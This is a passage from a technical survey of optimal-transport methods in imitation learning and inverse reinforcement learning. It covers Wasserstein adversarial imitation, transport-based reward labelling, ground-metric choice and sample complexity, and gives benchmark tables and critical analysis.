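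They also connect this to regularised inverse reinforcement learning, using a framework that Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. In that framework, a learner infers a cost function c, the negative of a reward, while paying a penalty ψ(c). It then finds the best policy for that cost. The two steps together amount to minimising −H(π) plus a distance between footprints, and the choice of ψ determines the distance. Xiao and colleagues show that W_1 comes from

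ψ(c) = max over footprints ρ of [ ⟨c, ρ − ρ_E⟩ − W_1(ρ, ρ_E) ]

For any cost c with slope at most one, ⟨c, ρ − ρ_E⟩ is at most W_1, so the bracket is never positive, and it is zero when ρ = ρ_E. The penalty is therefore zero for every such cost and all its shaped versions, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them.

Their algorithm alternates between training two neural networks. The reward network learns to give high values to the expert's state-action pairs and low values to the learner's, with a penalty when its slope exceeds one. The algorithm then updates the policy network with a small step towards higher reward and entropy.

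The main competing method was Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward derived from it is constant. Xiao and colleagues say their reward, by contrast, is still valid after training.

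The potential alone doesn't support that claim. Their experiments use a penalty on the squared amount by which r(y) − r(x) exceeds the distance between x and y. This penalty is zero for every reward with slope at most one, so at a match all of these rewards tie, including the constant ones. Their alternative, an exponential penalty, does break the tie, but in favour of a reward that is constant on all the pairs the expert visits. To see why, consider any two visited pairs x and y. At a match, their combined penalty is proportional to

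exp((r(y) − r(x))/ε) + exp((r(x) − r(y))/ε)

which is smallest when r(x) = r(y).

The policy step can supply the missing information, because at an equilibrium the learner's policy must also be the best response to the reward. Without the entropy bonus, if the learner matches the expert, the reward could still be any that explains the expert's behaviour and has slope at most one, including zero. With the bonus, the reward can be identified up to shaping, but only if the expert is a maximum-entropy agent with the same entropy weight as the learner and a reward with slope at most one. The identification then comes from the maximum-entropy model of behaviour that Cao and colleagues analysed, and transport only limits the slope.

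Xiao and colleagues also state a theorem that their algorithm converges to an optimal reward and policy. It assumes that the limits δₖ on successive policy changes shrink fast enough for the sum of √δₖ to be finite. This ensures that the policy converges, but it could stop short of matching the expert's behaviour. The proof also treats the objective as concave in the reward network's weights, which generally isn't true of neural networks. In the experiments the limit stayed at 0.01, so the theorem's condition didn't hold.

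The experiments went well. The table shows average returns on five simulated robot tasks, with 1 or 50 expert trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. WAIL is the Wasserstein method, and cloning is supervised learning of the expert's actions.

| Task | Expert | Cloning, 1 | GAIL, 1 | WAIL, 1 | Cloning, 50 | GAIL, 50 | WAIL, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7,089 | 0 | 5,940 | 7,092 | 6,296 | 7,027 | 7,092 |
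| Walker | 8,282 | 4 | 355 | 8,032 | 2,935 | 8,411 | 9,200 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,777 | 1,220 | −6,648 | 6,623 | 9,118 | 8,660 | 8,568 |
| Ant | 7,581 | 1,916 | 1,354 | 8,551 | 9,150 | 8,332 | 7,673 |
| Humanoid | 8,267 | 155 | 597 | 8,626 | 388 | 6,456 | 7,364 |

With one trajectory, WAIL was far ahead on four of the five tasks. With 50, cloning was best on HalfCheetah and Ant. Some averages are also uncertain. For example, WAIL's return on Humanoid with one trajectory had a standard deviation of 4,091.

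These returns measure how well the policy imitates the expert, not whether the learned reward is right. Xiao's group also plotted the learned reward on a two-dimensional projection of the Humanoid task's 393 state and action coordinates. WAIL's reward was smooth and rose along the directions of the expert's data, while GAIL's was often nearly constant. But limiting a reward's slope, as WAIL does, makes it smooth whether or not it is correct. Training a new agent on the learned reward in a changed environment would have been a more informative test, but the group left transfer to future work.

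### Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning

In a 2022 patent application, Riki Eto proposed another method, Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning, for problems such as planning work shifts. In each situation s, the expert picks one option from a list. Each option has numerical features, such as how many holiday requests it grants and how evenly it spreads the work. The method searches for weights φ that explain the expert's choices.

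Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, start from the W_1 distance between the expert's and the learner's decisions. They replace the functions with slope at most one by weighted sums of the features, and then swap the order of the minimisation and maximisation. This leaves the function

F(φ) = (1/N) Σₙ [ φ · a(φ, sₙ) − φ · aₙ ]

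where aₙ lists the features of the expert's choice in situation n, and a(φ, sₙ) lists those of the best option under φ. F is the average amount by which the expert's choices fall short of the best ones, as judged by the learner's weights. Kitaoka and Eto note that swapping the order isn't guaranteed to give an equivalent problem, so F needn't measure the original Wasserstein distance.

F is convex, because it is an average of maxima of linear functions minus a linear function. The learner can therefore minimise it by repeatedly lowering the weights of features that its choices have more of than the expert's, and raising the others. After each step it returns the weights to the allowed set, for example non-negative weights that sum to one, because otherwise setting them all to zero would make F zero.

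Kitaoka and Eto prove that the best weights found so far bring F within any chosen error of its minimum after finitely many steps. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but their sum must be infinite. Convexity makes this possible, and the networks in Wasserstein adversarial training generally lack it. Kitaoka and Eto leave open whether the learner ends up imitating the expert.

The sequel, *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023), assumes that some weights φ₀ explain all the expert's choices. The terms of F are then never negative, so if F is below ε, each term is below Nε, and every choice by the expert is within Nε of the best option under the learned weights. The theorem doesn't show how good the learner's choices are under the expert's weights.

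The sequel also proves that, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the learner makes all the same choices as the expert if and only if the average features of their choices are equal. But minimizing F doesn't guarantee that they are equal. Suppose the options have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert has weights (0.7, 0.3) and picks the first. If the learner has weights (0.5, 0.5), the options tie, so F is 0, its minimum. The paper's tie-breaking rule picks the option with the smaller first feature, so the learner picks the second option, unlike the expert.

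Even perfect imitation doesn't determine the weights. Weights of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) both reproduce the expert's choice. If the expert later has to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 3), the true weights favour the second option by 0.9 to 0.7. A learner with weights (0.51, 0.49) would agree, but one with (0.99, 0.01) would pick the first.

Later work on such problems, called inverse optimisation, minimises the same kind of loss. *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) studies gradient methods that find an exact solution in finite time when some decisions must be whole numbers. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) addresses how many steps these methods need. An exact solution here is a set of weights that fits every observed decision, but other weights can fit them too.

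### Measuring the path of training

An agent changes its policy many times during training, so its footprint traces a path. Nkhumise and colleagues use transport distances to measure that path from the first policy ρ₀ to the last, ρ_N, which they assume is optimal. They define two indices:

- The effort of sequential learning is the length of the path, Σₖ W_1(ρₖ, ρₖ₊₁), divided by the direct distance W_1(ρ₀, ρ_N). It is at least 1.
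- The optimal movement ratio is the share of the path's length that comes from steps ending closer to the optimal policy.

Suppose an agent in the corridor starts idle, learns to stop in cell 2, becomes idle again and finally copies the expert. If distance counts only cells, these three changes have lengths 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. The path is 7/4 long and the direct distance is 3/4, so the effort is 7/3, or about 2.3. Only the middle step leads away from the expert, so the movement ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71.

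The group compared several learning algorithms on a 5 × 5 gridworld with frequent rewards and deterministic transitions. The table shows averages over 40 runs. Q-learning estimates Q from experience, while DQN and soft actor-critic use neural networks. Posterior sampling tries actions according to how likely they are to be optimal, and UCRL2 explores more evenly.

| Algorithm | Effort | Movement ratio | Policy updates | Runs that succeeded |
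|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, always exploring | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic | 9.3 | 0.58 | 1,480 | 100% |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 226 | 98% |
| Q-learning, never exploring | 15.5 | 0.53 | 176 | 84% |
| Posterior sampling | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 | 100% |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 | 100% |

Posterior sampling needed the fewest updates, but each one changed its behaviour a lot, so its path was longer than soft actor-critic's. The order changed in other settings. With random transitions, posterior sampling had the lowest effort, at 55, while soft actor-critic and DQN were both around 450. DQN's effort is hard to interpret because the index assumes that training ends at an optimal policy, and DQN succeeded in only 24% of those runs. For one version of Q-learning, effort was lowest on a small grid with frequent rewards and highest on a 15 × 15 grid with rare ones.

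The return bound connects these paths to regret, because the total return lost over training is at most L/(1 − γ) times the sum of the distances from each policy to the optimal one. Nkhumise and colleagues therefore treat distance to the optimal policy as an analogue of regret, but a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss of return. For example, an open 5 × 5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners. If the reward makes them all equally good, an agent that switches between them adds to its effort without losing any return.

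The experiments don't use plain W_1 either. The group estimated the distances with the optimal transport dataset distance, which compares labelled datasets, using states as inputs and actions as labels. It measures the distance between two actions by comparing the states in which the policies take them. In a problem with only one state, all actions are at distance zero, so the method can't distinguish any two policies, even if one has a much higher return. The return bound therefore doesn't hold for this distance in general.

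Sampling error may also lengthen the measured paths. The group's bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of updates. Training took more than 22,000 updates on Mountain Car, a task with continuous states, and measured effort was 1,619 for soft actor-critic and 1,881 for DDPG, another neural-network method. Both had movement ratios of about 0.5, which the group describes as chance level. The ratio stayed near 0.5 for most of training and rose sharply just before the end, though the rise came earlier for soft actor-critic than for DDPG. Nkhumise and colleagues interpret the long flat stretch as pure exploration, but random errors in the estimated distances could produce a similar pattern.

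## How do imitation methods turn a transport plan into a reward, and is transport needed?

Wasserstein adversarial imitation has to train a network to supply its reward, but a transport plan gives a reward directly. We find the cheapest plan between the states in a learner's trajectory and those in an expert's, and give each learner state minus the cost of the mass that leaves it:

r(sₜ) = −Σᵤ c(sₜ, eᵤ) Γ*(t, u)

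Here sₜ is the learner's state at time t, eᵤ is the expert's state at time u, c is the cost of moving a unit of mass between them, and Γ* is the transport plan with the lowest total cost. All states in a trajectory have equal mass. The rewards sum to minus the total transport cost, so increasing the sum brings the learner's trajectory closer to the expert's.

Suppose a robot moves along a rail. The expert's recording has two states, at positions 0 and 3, and the learner's has three, at positions 0, 1 and 3. Each expert state has mass 1/2, each learner state has mass 1/3, and the transport cost is the distance between positions.

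| Learner's position | Mass sent to expert's 0 | Mass sent to expert's 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −(1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 2) = −1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The state at position 1 has to split its mass because each of the expert's two states can receive only another 1/6 of the mass. The total transport cost is 1/2, which is W_1 between the two trajectories.

### Labelling recorded data

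Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, used this formula to add rewards to recordings that lack them. Their method, Optimal Transport Reward labelling, is for offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. It needs at least one expert demonstration and has four steps:

1. For each recorded trajectory, calculate the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two state vectors, from every state to every expert state.
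2. Find the entropically regularised plan by Sinkhorn iteration.
3. Label each state using the formula above. If there are several demonstrations, do this for each one and keep the labels with the highest total.
4. Replace each label r with α exp(βr) for positive constants α and β, rescale the results, and run an ordinary offline learning algorithm on them.

They tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100. They used the recorded trajectory with the highest true return as the demonstration, hid all the other rewards, and trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL). Over nine walking and running datasets, IQL scored a total of 685.5 with the labels and 692.4 with the true rewards, while cloning all the recorded actions scored 466.7. With ten demonstrations, the total for the labels rose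 to 694.3. The labels also slightly outperformed the true rewards on maze tasks (384.0 to 378.0) and on tasks with a robot hand (122.2 to 118.1). Labelling a million steps took about a minute.

These 2023 results show that the labels were useful for training, but not that they were close to the true rewards. On one dataset of a hopping robot, training on the labels gave a score of 78.7, while training on the true rewards gave 66.2. The score therefore doesn't measure how accurate a reward is, since the true rewards are accurate by definition and still led to a lower score.

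### Other ways to build the plan

Luo's method needs the whole trajectory before it can assign a reward to any state. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a greedy plan that gives a reward at every step. The plan sends the mass of the learner's current state to the nearest expert states that earlier learner states have not already filled. This plan is valid but may not be optimal, so its cost is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

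For example, suppose the expert's states are again 0 and 3, and the learner visits 1 and then 0. The greedy plan matches 1 with 0, which leaves only 3 for the learner's second state, for a total distance of 1 + 3 = 4. Matching 1 with 3 and 0 with 0 would have given a total of 2. The greedy plan would have produced this better matching if the learner had visited 0 first, so the reward for a state depends on which states the learner visited earlier.

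*Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) uses the regularised plan but also learns the cost. A neural network maps state-action pairs to features, and training alternates between changing the features to increase the distance between learner and expert, and changing the policy to reduce it. With 16 demonstrations of a simulated humanoid, the agent averaged a return of 6,380, about the same as the expert's 6,303. Without the learned cost, the method failed. For example, on the hopping task with two demonstrations, the return fell from 3,377 to 265.

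But a learned cost isn't always necessary. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) got good results with a fixed one. Its method matches transitions (pairs of consecutive states), so it doesn't need the expert's actions. The table shows average returns as a share of the expert's, after a million steps of practice with one demonstration. The researchers adapted the two older methods to work without actions.

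| Task | Transition matching | Greedy plan | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.41 |
| Humanoid | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The comparison puts the learned-cost method at a disadvantage, since it can't reuse old experience and had about 12 million steps on most tasks in Papagiannis and Li's own tests. But when Chang and colleagues used the learned cost in their own method, performance fell on all five tasks. Using the greedy plan in their method lowered performance by 45% on HalfCheetah and by 1% to 19% on the other tasks. Matching single states instead of transitions lowered performance by 34% on Walker and made almost no difference on the others.

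A transition records which of two states came first, so matching transitions preserves some of the order of events. Other methods build the order into the plan. TemporalOT, a 2024 method described by Zhu and colleagues, allows mass to move only between states at similar times, for example within ten steps of each other. It also compares short runs of states instead of single ones, so one coincidental resemblance matters less. Both changes assume that the learner moves at roughly the expert's speed. A related method, AILOT, uses learned features to compare pairs of states a fixed number of steps apart, so two states count as similar only if they also lead to similar states.

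None of these costs makes sense if the expert and the learner have different bodies, because their states have different coordinates. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance instead, which compares distances within each body's own space. It looks for the plan Γ with the smallest value of

Σ |d_L(x, x′) − d_E(y, y′)|² Γ(x, y) Γ(x′, y′)

where x and x′ are state-action pairs of the learner, y and y′ are state-action pairs of the expert, and d_L and d_E are the distances in their two spaces. The plan again determines a reward for each of the learner's state-action pairs. But a mirror image has the same internal distances as the original. Compared by cells, an agent that starts in cell 3 of the corridor and walks to cell 1 is at distance zero from the expert, even if only cell 3 has any reward.

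### Why the labels don't estimate the expert's reward

Unlike a reward function, a plan can give the same state different labels in different trajectories. On the rail, position 3 had a label of 0 when the learner visited 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the learner instead goes straight to the end and stays there, visiting 0, 3 and 3. The expert's state at 0 must receive a mass of 1/2, but the learner's state at 0 supplies only 1/3. The other 1/6 has to come from position 3, at a transport cost of 1/6 × 3 = 1/2. If the two visits to position 3 share this cost equally, each gets a label of −1/4, which is lower than before even though the learner reached the end sooner.

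Papagiannis and Li point out that this dependence on the rest of the trajectory can make learning harder. Averaging a state's labels over many trajectories would give a proper reward function, but that function would change with the trajectories chosen.

Processing the labels moves them further from a transport distance. Suppose one trajectory has step costs of 0 and 2, and another has 1 and 1. Both total 2, but summing exp(−cost) over the steps gives 1.14 for the first and 0.74 for the second. The exponential also makes every label positive, so in tasks where the episode ends if the robot falls over, the robot gains by staying upright whether or not it resembles the expert. Papagiannis and Li add a constant to their labels and report that this helped in tasks that need such a survival bonus. Part of the training signal therefore comes from the researchers' knowledge of the task.

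Even without these complications, the labels would measure resemblance to the expert, which is valuable in some new environments but not others. If "left" and "right" swap effects in the corridor, for example, labels based on states still reward the agent for reaching cell 3, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's centroid reward makes it push against the wall.

But suppose cell 2 has a puddle, and the true reward is 0, −0.1 and 1 in cells 1, 2 and 3. Crossing the puddle is worthwhile, so the expert behaves as before. If someone then closes cell 3, the best policy is to stay in cell 1. An agent trained to resemble the expert will instead stop in cell 2, because that puts its footprint at a distance of 1/4 from the expert's, compared with 3/4 for staying in cell 1.

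Chang and colleagues found that their labels were strongly correlated with the true reward. They produced trajectories of varying quality by adding random noise to the expert's actions, which lowers both the true return and the resemblance to the expert. The test included no agent that performed well in a different way from the expert, so it didn't cover cases where return is high but resemblance is low. Even among their trained agents, closer resemblance sometimes didn't mean higher return. On Walker, for example, the agent trained with the greedy plan ended closer to the expert in Wasserstein distance than the agent trained by transition matching, but had a lower return.

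### Measuring resemblance without a plan

If the labels only need to measure resemblance, a simpler measure might be enough. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) tested two rules that don't require solving a transport problem.

The nearest-state rule, which they call Min-Dist, gives each learner state minus its distance to the closest expert state:

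r(sₜ) = −minᵤ c(sₜ, eᵤ)

The segment-matching rule, Seg-Match, adds time order. It divides the expert's trajectory as evenly as possible into consecutive segments, one per learner step, and compares the learner's state at step t only with the states in segment t. If the learner has more steps than the expert, it compares the extra steps with the expert's final state.

The next table gives the average cost per step for five trajectories on the rail, under both rules and under plain transport. The expert's states are still 0 and 3, and the reward is minus the cost.

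| Learner's positions | Transport | Nearest state | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.00 |

Transport and the nearest-state rule both ignore order, so reversing a trajectory doesn't change its score. The nearest-state rule also gives a perfect score to a robot that never leaves position 0.

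The rules are more closely related than they look. When the two trajectories have the same length, segment matching pairs the learner's first state with the expert's first, the second with the second, and so on. This is a valid transport plan, though usually not the cheapest. The nearest-state rule is what remains of transport if we drop the condition that every expert state must receive its share of the mass. So for trajectories of equal length

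nearest-state cost ≤ transport cost ≤ segment-matching cost

TemporalOT's timing restriction falls between the last two. A window of zero steps allows only the segment-matching plan, and an unlimited window allows every plan.

### Results on 32 benchmarks

Dong and colleagues compared the two simple rules with Luo's transport labels and TemporalOT on 23 offline D4RL datasets and nine online tasks, in which the agent practises as it learns. Offline, they used one demonstration, cosine distance and mostly ten random seeds. They repeated some tests with two other learning algorithms, ReBRAC and TD3+BC, to check whether the results depended on IQL. Online, they used DrQ-v2, which learns from images. The table gives total scores.

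| Algorithm and tasks | True reward | Transport | TemporalOT | Segment matching | Nearest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, 9 locomotion datasets | 709.1 | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 |
| IQL, 8 robot-hand datasets | 147.9 | 137.1 | 139.9 | 133.7 | 129.0 |
| IQL, 6 maze datasets | 390.3 | 385.2 | 382.7 | 383.9 | 403.9 |
| ReBRAC, 9 locomotion datasets | 796.2 | 752.5 | 759.1 | 758.9 | 758.1 |
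| TD3+BC, 9 locomotion datasets | 682.9 | 631.2 | 647.3 | 599.4 | 601.9 |
| DrQ-v2, 9 online robot-arm tasks | 187.6 | 391.9 | 449.6 | 413.4 | 0 |

In the offline tests with IQL, the nearest-state rule did about as well as transport. The total scores across the three groups were 1,184 for transport, 1,218 for TemporalOT, 1,226 for segment matching and 1,212 for the nearest-state rule. The robot-hand datasets contribute little to the comparison, because every method, including training on the true reward, scored below 4 on six of the eight.

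The ranking of the four rules changes with the experimental setup. When Dong's group replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance, transport's score on the locomotion datasets rose from 661.6 to 698.2, the best of the four, while TemporalOT's fell from 695.3 to 660.2. With TD3+BC, both transport methods beat both simple rules, but the scores varied widely between seeds. With ReBRAC tuned separately for each rule and dataset, all four scored within seven points of one another. Without that tuning, segment matching scored only 2.4 on one dataset, where the others scored between 47 and 50.

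The ReBRAC results also weaken Luo's finding that transport labels can replace the true rewards. ReBRAC made better use of the true rewards than IQL did, and none of the four rules matched them. The gap was larger on eight of the hand and maze datasets, where ReBRAC scored 656.5 with the true rewards, 482.5 with transport and 473.1 with segment matching, although the labels' scores come from only three seeds. The labels seem to lack information in the true rewards that ReBRAC could use and IQL could not.

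Time order mattered more when there were several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, and kept the labels from whichever demonstration gave a trajectory the highest total. As demonstrations were added, scores fell for transport and the nearest-state rule but held up for TemporalOT and segment matching. They explain that, with many demonstrations, a state is likely to resemble some expert state from the wrong stage of the task. The quality of the demonstrations may also have contributed. They were the trajectories with the highest true returns, so each additional one was no better than those before it, and a mediocre trajectory could get high labels by resembling a mediocre demonstration. The extra demonstrations also made transport slow. With 20 demonstrations, labelling one maze dataset took 48 minutes, while training took 20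 minutes.

Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much less average transport reward an agent can earn when trained on nearest-state labels instead of transport labels. The bound therefore concerns how well the agent follows the expert, not how much true reward it earns. Its main part compares how far nearest-state rewards exceed transport rewards along the path of the agent trained on nearest-state labels with how far they exceed them in the recorded data. The bound is small if this agent stays close to the whole demonstration, and large if it collects nearest-state rewards that the transport labels would not give, for example by standing still at the start.

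### Does it matter that transport covers the whole demonstration?

The best argument for transport is that it penalises a learner for covering only part of what the expert did. Every expert state has to receive its share of the mass, so a robot that never leaves position 0 is penalised for missing the time the expert spent at position 3, whereas the nearest-state rule would not penalise it at all.

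The offline results show no benefit from this. One likely reason is that offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which is mostly of moving robots. A running robot also repeats the same few poses, so it can hardly match one part of the expert's stride without going through the rest.

In the online tasks, by contrast, a simulated robot arm starts with no training and two demonstrations, and must do things like open a door or push a cylinder to a target. Transport labels led to an average success rate of 43.5% over the nine tasks, while the nearest-state rule led to 0% on every task. The true reward averaged only 20.8%, because it is sparse and on several tasks the agent never learned anything from it. On two tasks, however, the true reward led to 86% success, while the best of the labels reached 23% on one and 67% on the other.

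Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of the nearest-state rule to its lack of time order and conclude that time order is essential online, but coverage seems to matter more. Plain transport also ignores time order and differs from the nearest-state rule mainly in coverage, yet it scores 43.5 percentage points higher. TemporalOT's additions raise the score by another 6.4 points. Segment matching beat transport on all nine tasks, but by only 2.4 points on average, or 5.3 after the researchers smoothed its rewards over time. Dong and colleagues also note that an agent can get undeserved credit for states near the start of the task, which is consistent with poor coverage. They don't report what the failed agents did, so we can't be sure that they stood still.

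Segment matching's results are not evidence against coverage, because it also covers the whole demonstration. All episodes in these tasks have a fixed length, so it pairs each learner step with the expert step at the same time index. The online results do show that searching for the optimal plan is unnecessary, since a fixed plan did as well or slightly better with much less computation.

A fixed plan should do worse when the learner works at a different speed from the expert. On the rail, segment matching gives a cost of 1.00 to a robot that waits for one step and then moves to the end, but 0.67 to a robot that is only a third of the way there at the second step. Transport gives both a cost of 0.50. Dong and colleagues assume similar speeds and didn't vary them. They mention ORCA, a 2025 method that rewards covering a demonstration in the right order even when the timing differs, but didn't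 test it.

They also didn't test coverage without either transport or time order. Such a test could add the average distance from each expert state to the closest learner state to the nearest-state cost. The robot that never leaves position 0 would then have a cost of 1.5 for missing position 3, just as it does under transport. If this rule succeeded on the robot-arm tasks, coverage alone could explain most of transport's advantage over the nearest-state rule.

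Matching the whole demonstration can also be a disadvantage, for instance if the expert took a detour or dropped something. Zhu and colleagues describe partial transport, which matches only a chosen fraction of the mass, and unbalanced transport, which allows mismatches but penalizes them. Both would let the learner skip some of the demonstration, but someone has to decide how much. If the learner may skip everything except the starting position, it has no reason to move.

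## How do the ground metric, sample size and computation affect the measured distance?

Dong's tests showed that switching from cosine to Euclidean distance can change which labelling rule does best. A transport distance between two policies likewise depends on the ground metric, as well as on how many states we sample and how the solver approximates the transport plan. Any of these choices can change which of two policies looks closer to the expert.

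### Two rooms and a wall

Two rooms lie side by side, separated by a wall five cells long with a doorway at one end. The expert starts in the right-hand room, next to the doorway, walks five cells along the wall and stops at a charger. Learner A goes through the doorway, walks down the other side of the wall and stops directly opposite the charger. Learner B follows the expert's path but stops after one step, four cells short of the charger. If the discount factor is close to 1, each agent spends almost all of its discounted time where it stops, so W_1 between a learner and the expert is approximately the distance between their stopping places.

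| | Straight-line distance from the expert | Travel distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A, behind the wall | 1 | 11 |
| Learner B, in the same room | 4 | 4 |

To reach the charger, A would have to walk five cells back to the doorway, one cell through it and five cells down the other side. B is therefore closer to the expert by walking distance, even though A is closer in a straight line.

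Which metric is better depends on the reward. If the reward falls by 1 for each step the agent would need to reach the charger, B does better. If the expert stops there to pick up a radio signal that passes through the wall and weakens by 1 per cell, A does better. We don't know the reward, so choosing a metric means assuming which differences between states affect it.

The choice of ground metric affects the return bound from W_1. The walking reward has slope 1 in travel distance but slope 11 in straight-line distance, because it changes by 11 across the wall. The radio reward has slope at most 1 in both, since a walk is never shorter than a straight line. Using travel distance therefore covers more rewards under the same slope limit, but gives a looser bound for the radio reward.

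Travel distance can be small between states with very different rewards. In the earlier example, the cliff was one step from safety, but the reward there was lower by 100. Travel distance also isn't symmetric if, for example, a robot can drop off a ledge but not climb back up, and the transport cost built on it is then not a true distance.

The choice of units can also change which learner is closer to the expert. Suppose one learner differs from the expert by half a metre and another by an angle of 3 degrees. The first is closer if we measure length in metres, but switching to centimetres makes the second closer. Zhu and colleagues recommend normalising coordinates with different units so that none dominates the cost.

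### Learning the metric from recordings

Designers often can't specify a ground metric by hand, so some methods, such as PW-DICE, learn one. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) introduced PW-DICE in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*. They first ran Luo's reward labelling with cosine and Euclidean distance and found that the choice significantly affected performance. PW-DICE uses the expert's states without its actions, plus recordings of other agents. It looks for the state distribution with the lowest transport cost to the expert's, adding one penalty that smooths the transport plan and another that keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. It then copies the recorded actions, weighted to reproduce that distribution.

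The cost of matching a learner's state s with an expert's state e is

c(s, e) = β‖g(s) − g(e)‖² − R(s)

The neural network g learns to place consecutive states close together and other pairs far apart. States on opposite sides of the wall should end up far apart, because no recording moves directly from one side to the other. R(s) is high where the expert goes more often than the other agents, and β sets the balance between g and R. The paper's formula for the learned cost adds R, which would raise the cost of the states where R is high, but its comparison with an earlier method subtracts R, which is what the idea requires.

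R depends only on the learner's state, so once the learner's distribution of visited states is fixed, R adds the same total to every transport plan and doesn't affect which states are matched. It acts as an ordinary reward for visiting states the expert favors. In tests by Yan and colleagues, R, the learned distance, Euclidean distance and cosine distance each failed when used alone. R with the learned distance worked best, but R with cosine distance also worked well. The tests therefore support combining R with a distance more clearly than they support learning that distance.

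Two other tests also provide little evidence about the metric's effect. In random environments with 20 states, PW-DICE came closer to the expert's return than two methods based on divergences, but the distance between any two different states was set to 1, which turns W_1 into total variation. In the second test, the researchers multiplied each state by a random matrix, which distorts straight-line distances, and PW-DICE was generally more robust than SMODICE, one of the divergence methods. Multiplying the states by an invertible matrix doesn't change a divergence, so SMODICE's difficulties probably came from training its networks on distorted inputs.

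Yan's group compute the transport plan directly because methods that train a Kantorovich potential usually limit its slope with a gradient penalty, which ties the ground metric to Euclidean distance. Duality itself works with any ground metric, as does the pairwise penalty in Xiao's method.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the gradient penalty but measure Euclidean distance in a learned space. Their method, LWAIL, first learns to predict how often, after discounting, an agent in state s will visit state s₊ while heading for a goal z:

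V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are vectors representing the two states, and T(z) is a matrix that depends on the goal z. This stage uses 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from an agent acting at random. LWAIL then freezes φ and runs adversarial imitation, using the distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) as the ground metric. The imitation stage needs one expert trajectory, without actions, and a million environment steps.

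The table compares LWAIL with versions that use other spaces. An expert scores about 100. CURL learns to treat noisy copies of a state as similar.

| Space used for distances | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw states | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| CURL | 105.7 | 87.6 | 103.0 | 52.0 | 87.1 |
| PW-DICE's learned space | 110.6 | 46.1 | 106.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
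| LWAIL's learned space | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |

Almost all of the gain over raw states comes from Walker and Ant. Differences of a few points mean little, because each score averages five runs and LWAIL averaged 95.8 in another of the paper's experiments, which used the same tasks with no added noise.

The difference was larger in two mazes, where walls make straight-line distance misleading. From the usual starting positions, LWAIL scored 144.6 in one maze and 156.7 in the other, while the version using raw states scored 117.9 and 148.3. When the researchers added a little noise to the starting state, LWAIL's scores hardly changed, but the raw-state version's fell to −17.0 and −11.1. In a maze with a four-legged robot, LWAIL scored 34.8 and the raw-state version practically 0. SMODICE, which has no ground metric, scored higher than both, at 44.4.

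A metric that helps one algorithm can harm another. When Yang and colleagues used their learned space in WDAIL, another Wasserstein imitation method, WDAIL's average score on the four robot tasks fell from 89.9 to 53.0. Imitation scores are therefore an indirect test of a metric. In a maze, a more direct test would compare the learned distances with shortest paths on the map. The training data also matter. If a random agent never finds the doorway between two rooms, its data provide no evidence about how far apart the rooms are.

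### How many samples does the distance need?

We could calculate footprints exactly in the corridor, but in most tasks we have only recorded states. The usual estimate gives each of n sampled states a mass of 1/n. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the average W_1 between such a sample and the true distribution, for independent samples from a cube with sides of length 1. Up to constants that depend on d, the worst-case rates are:

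| Dimension d | Average error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 2 | (log n / n)^(1/2) | Slightly more than 4 times |
| 3 or more | n^(−1/d) | 2ᵈ times as much |

In ten dimensions, halving the error in the estimated distance takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data. The error in an ordinary average falls with sample size n as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so halving it takes four times the data.

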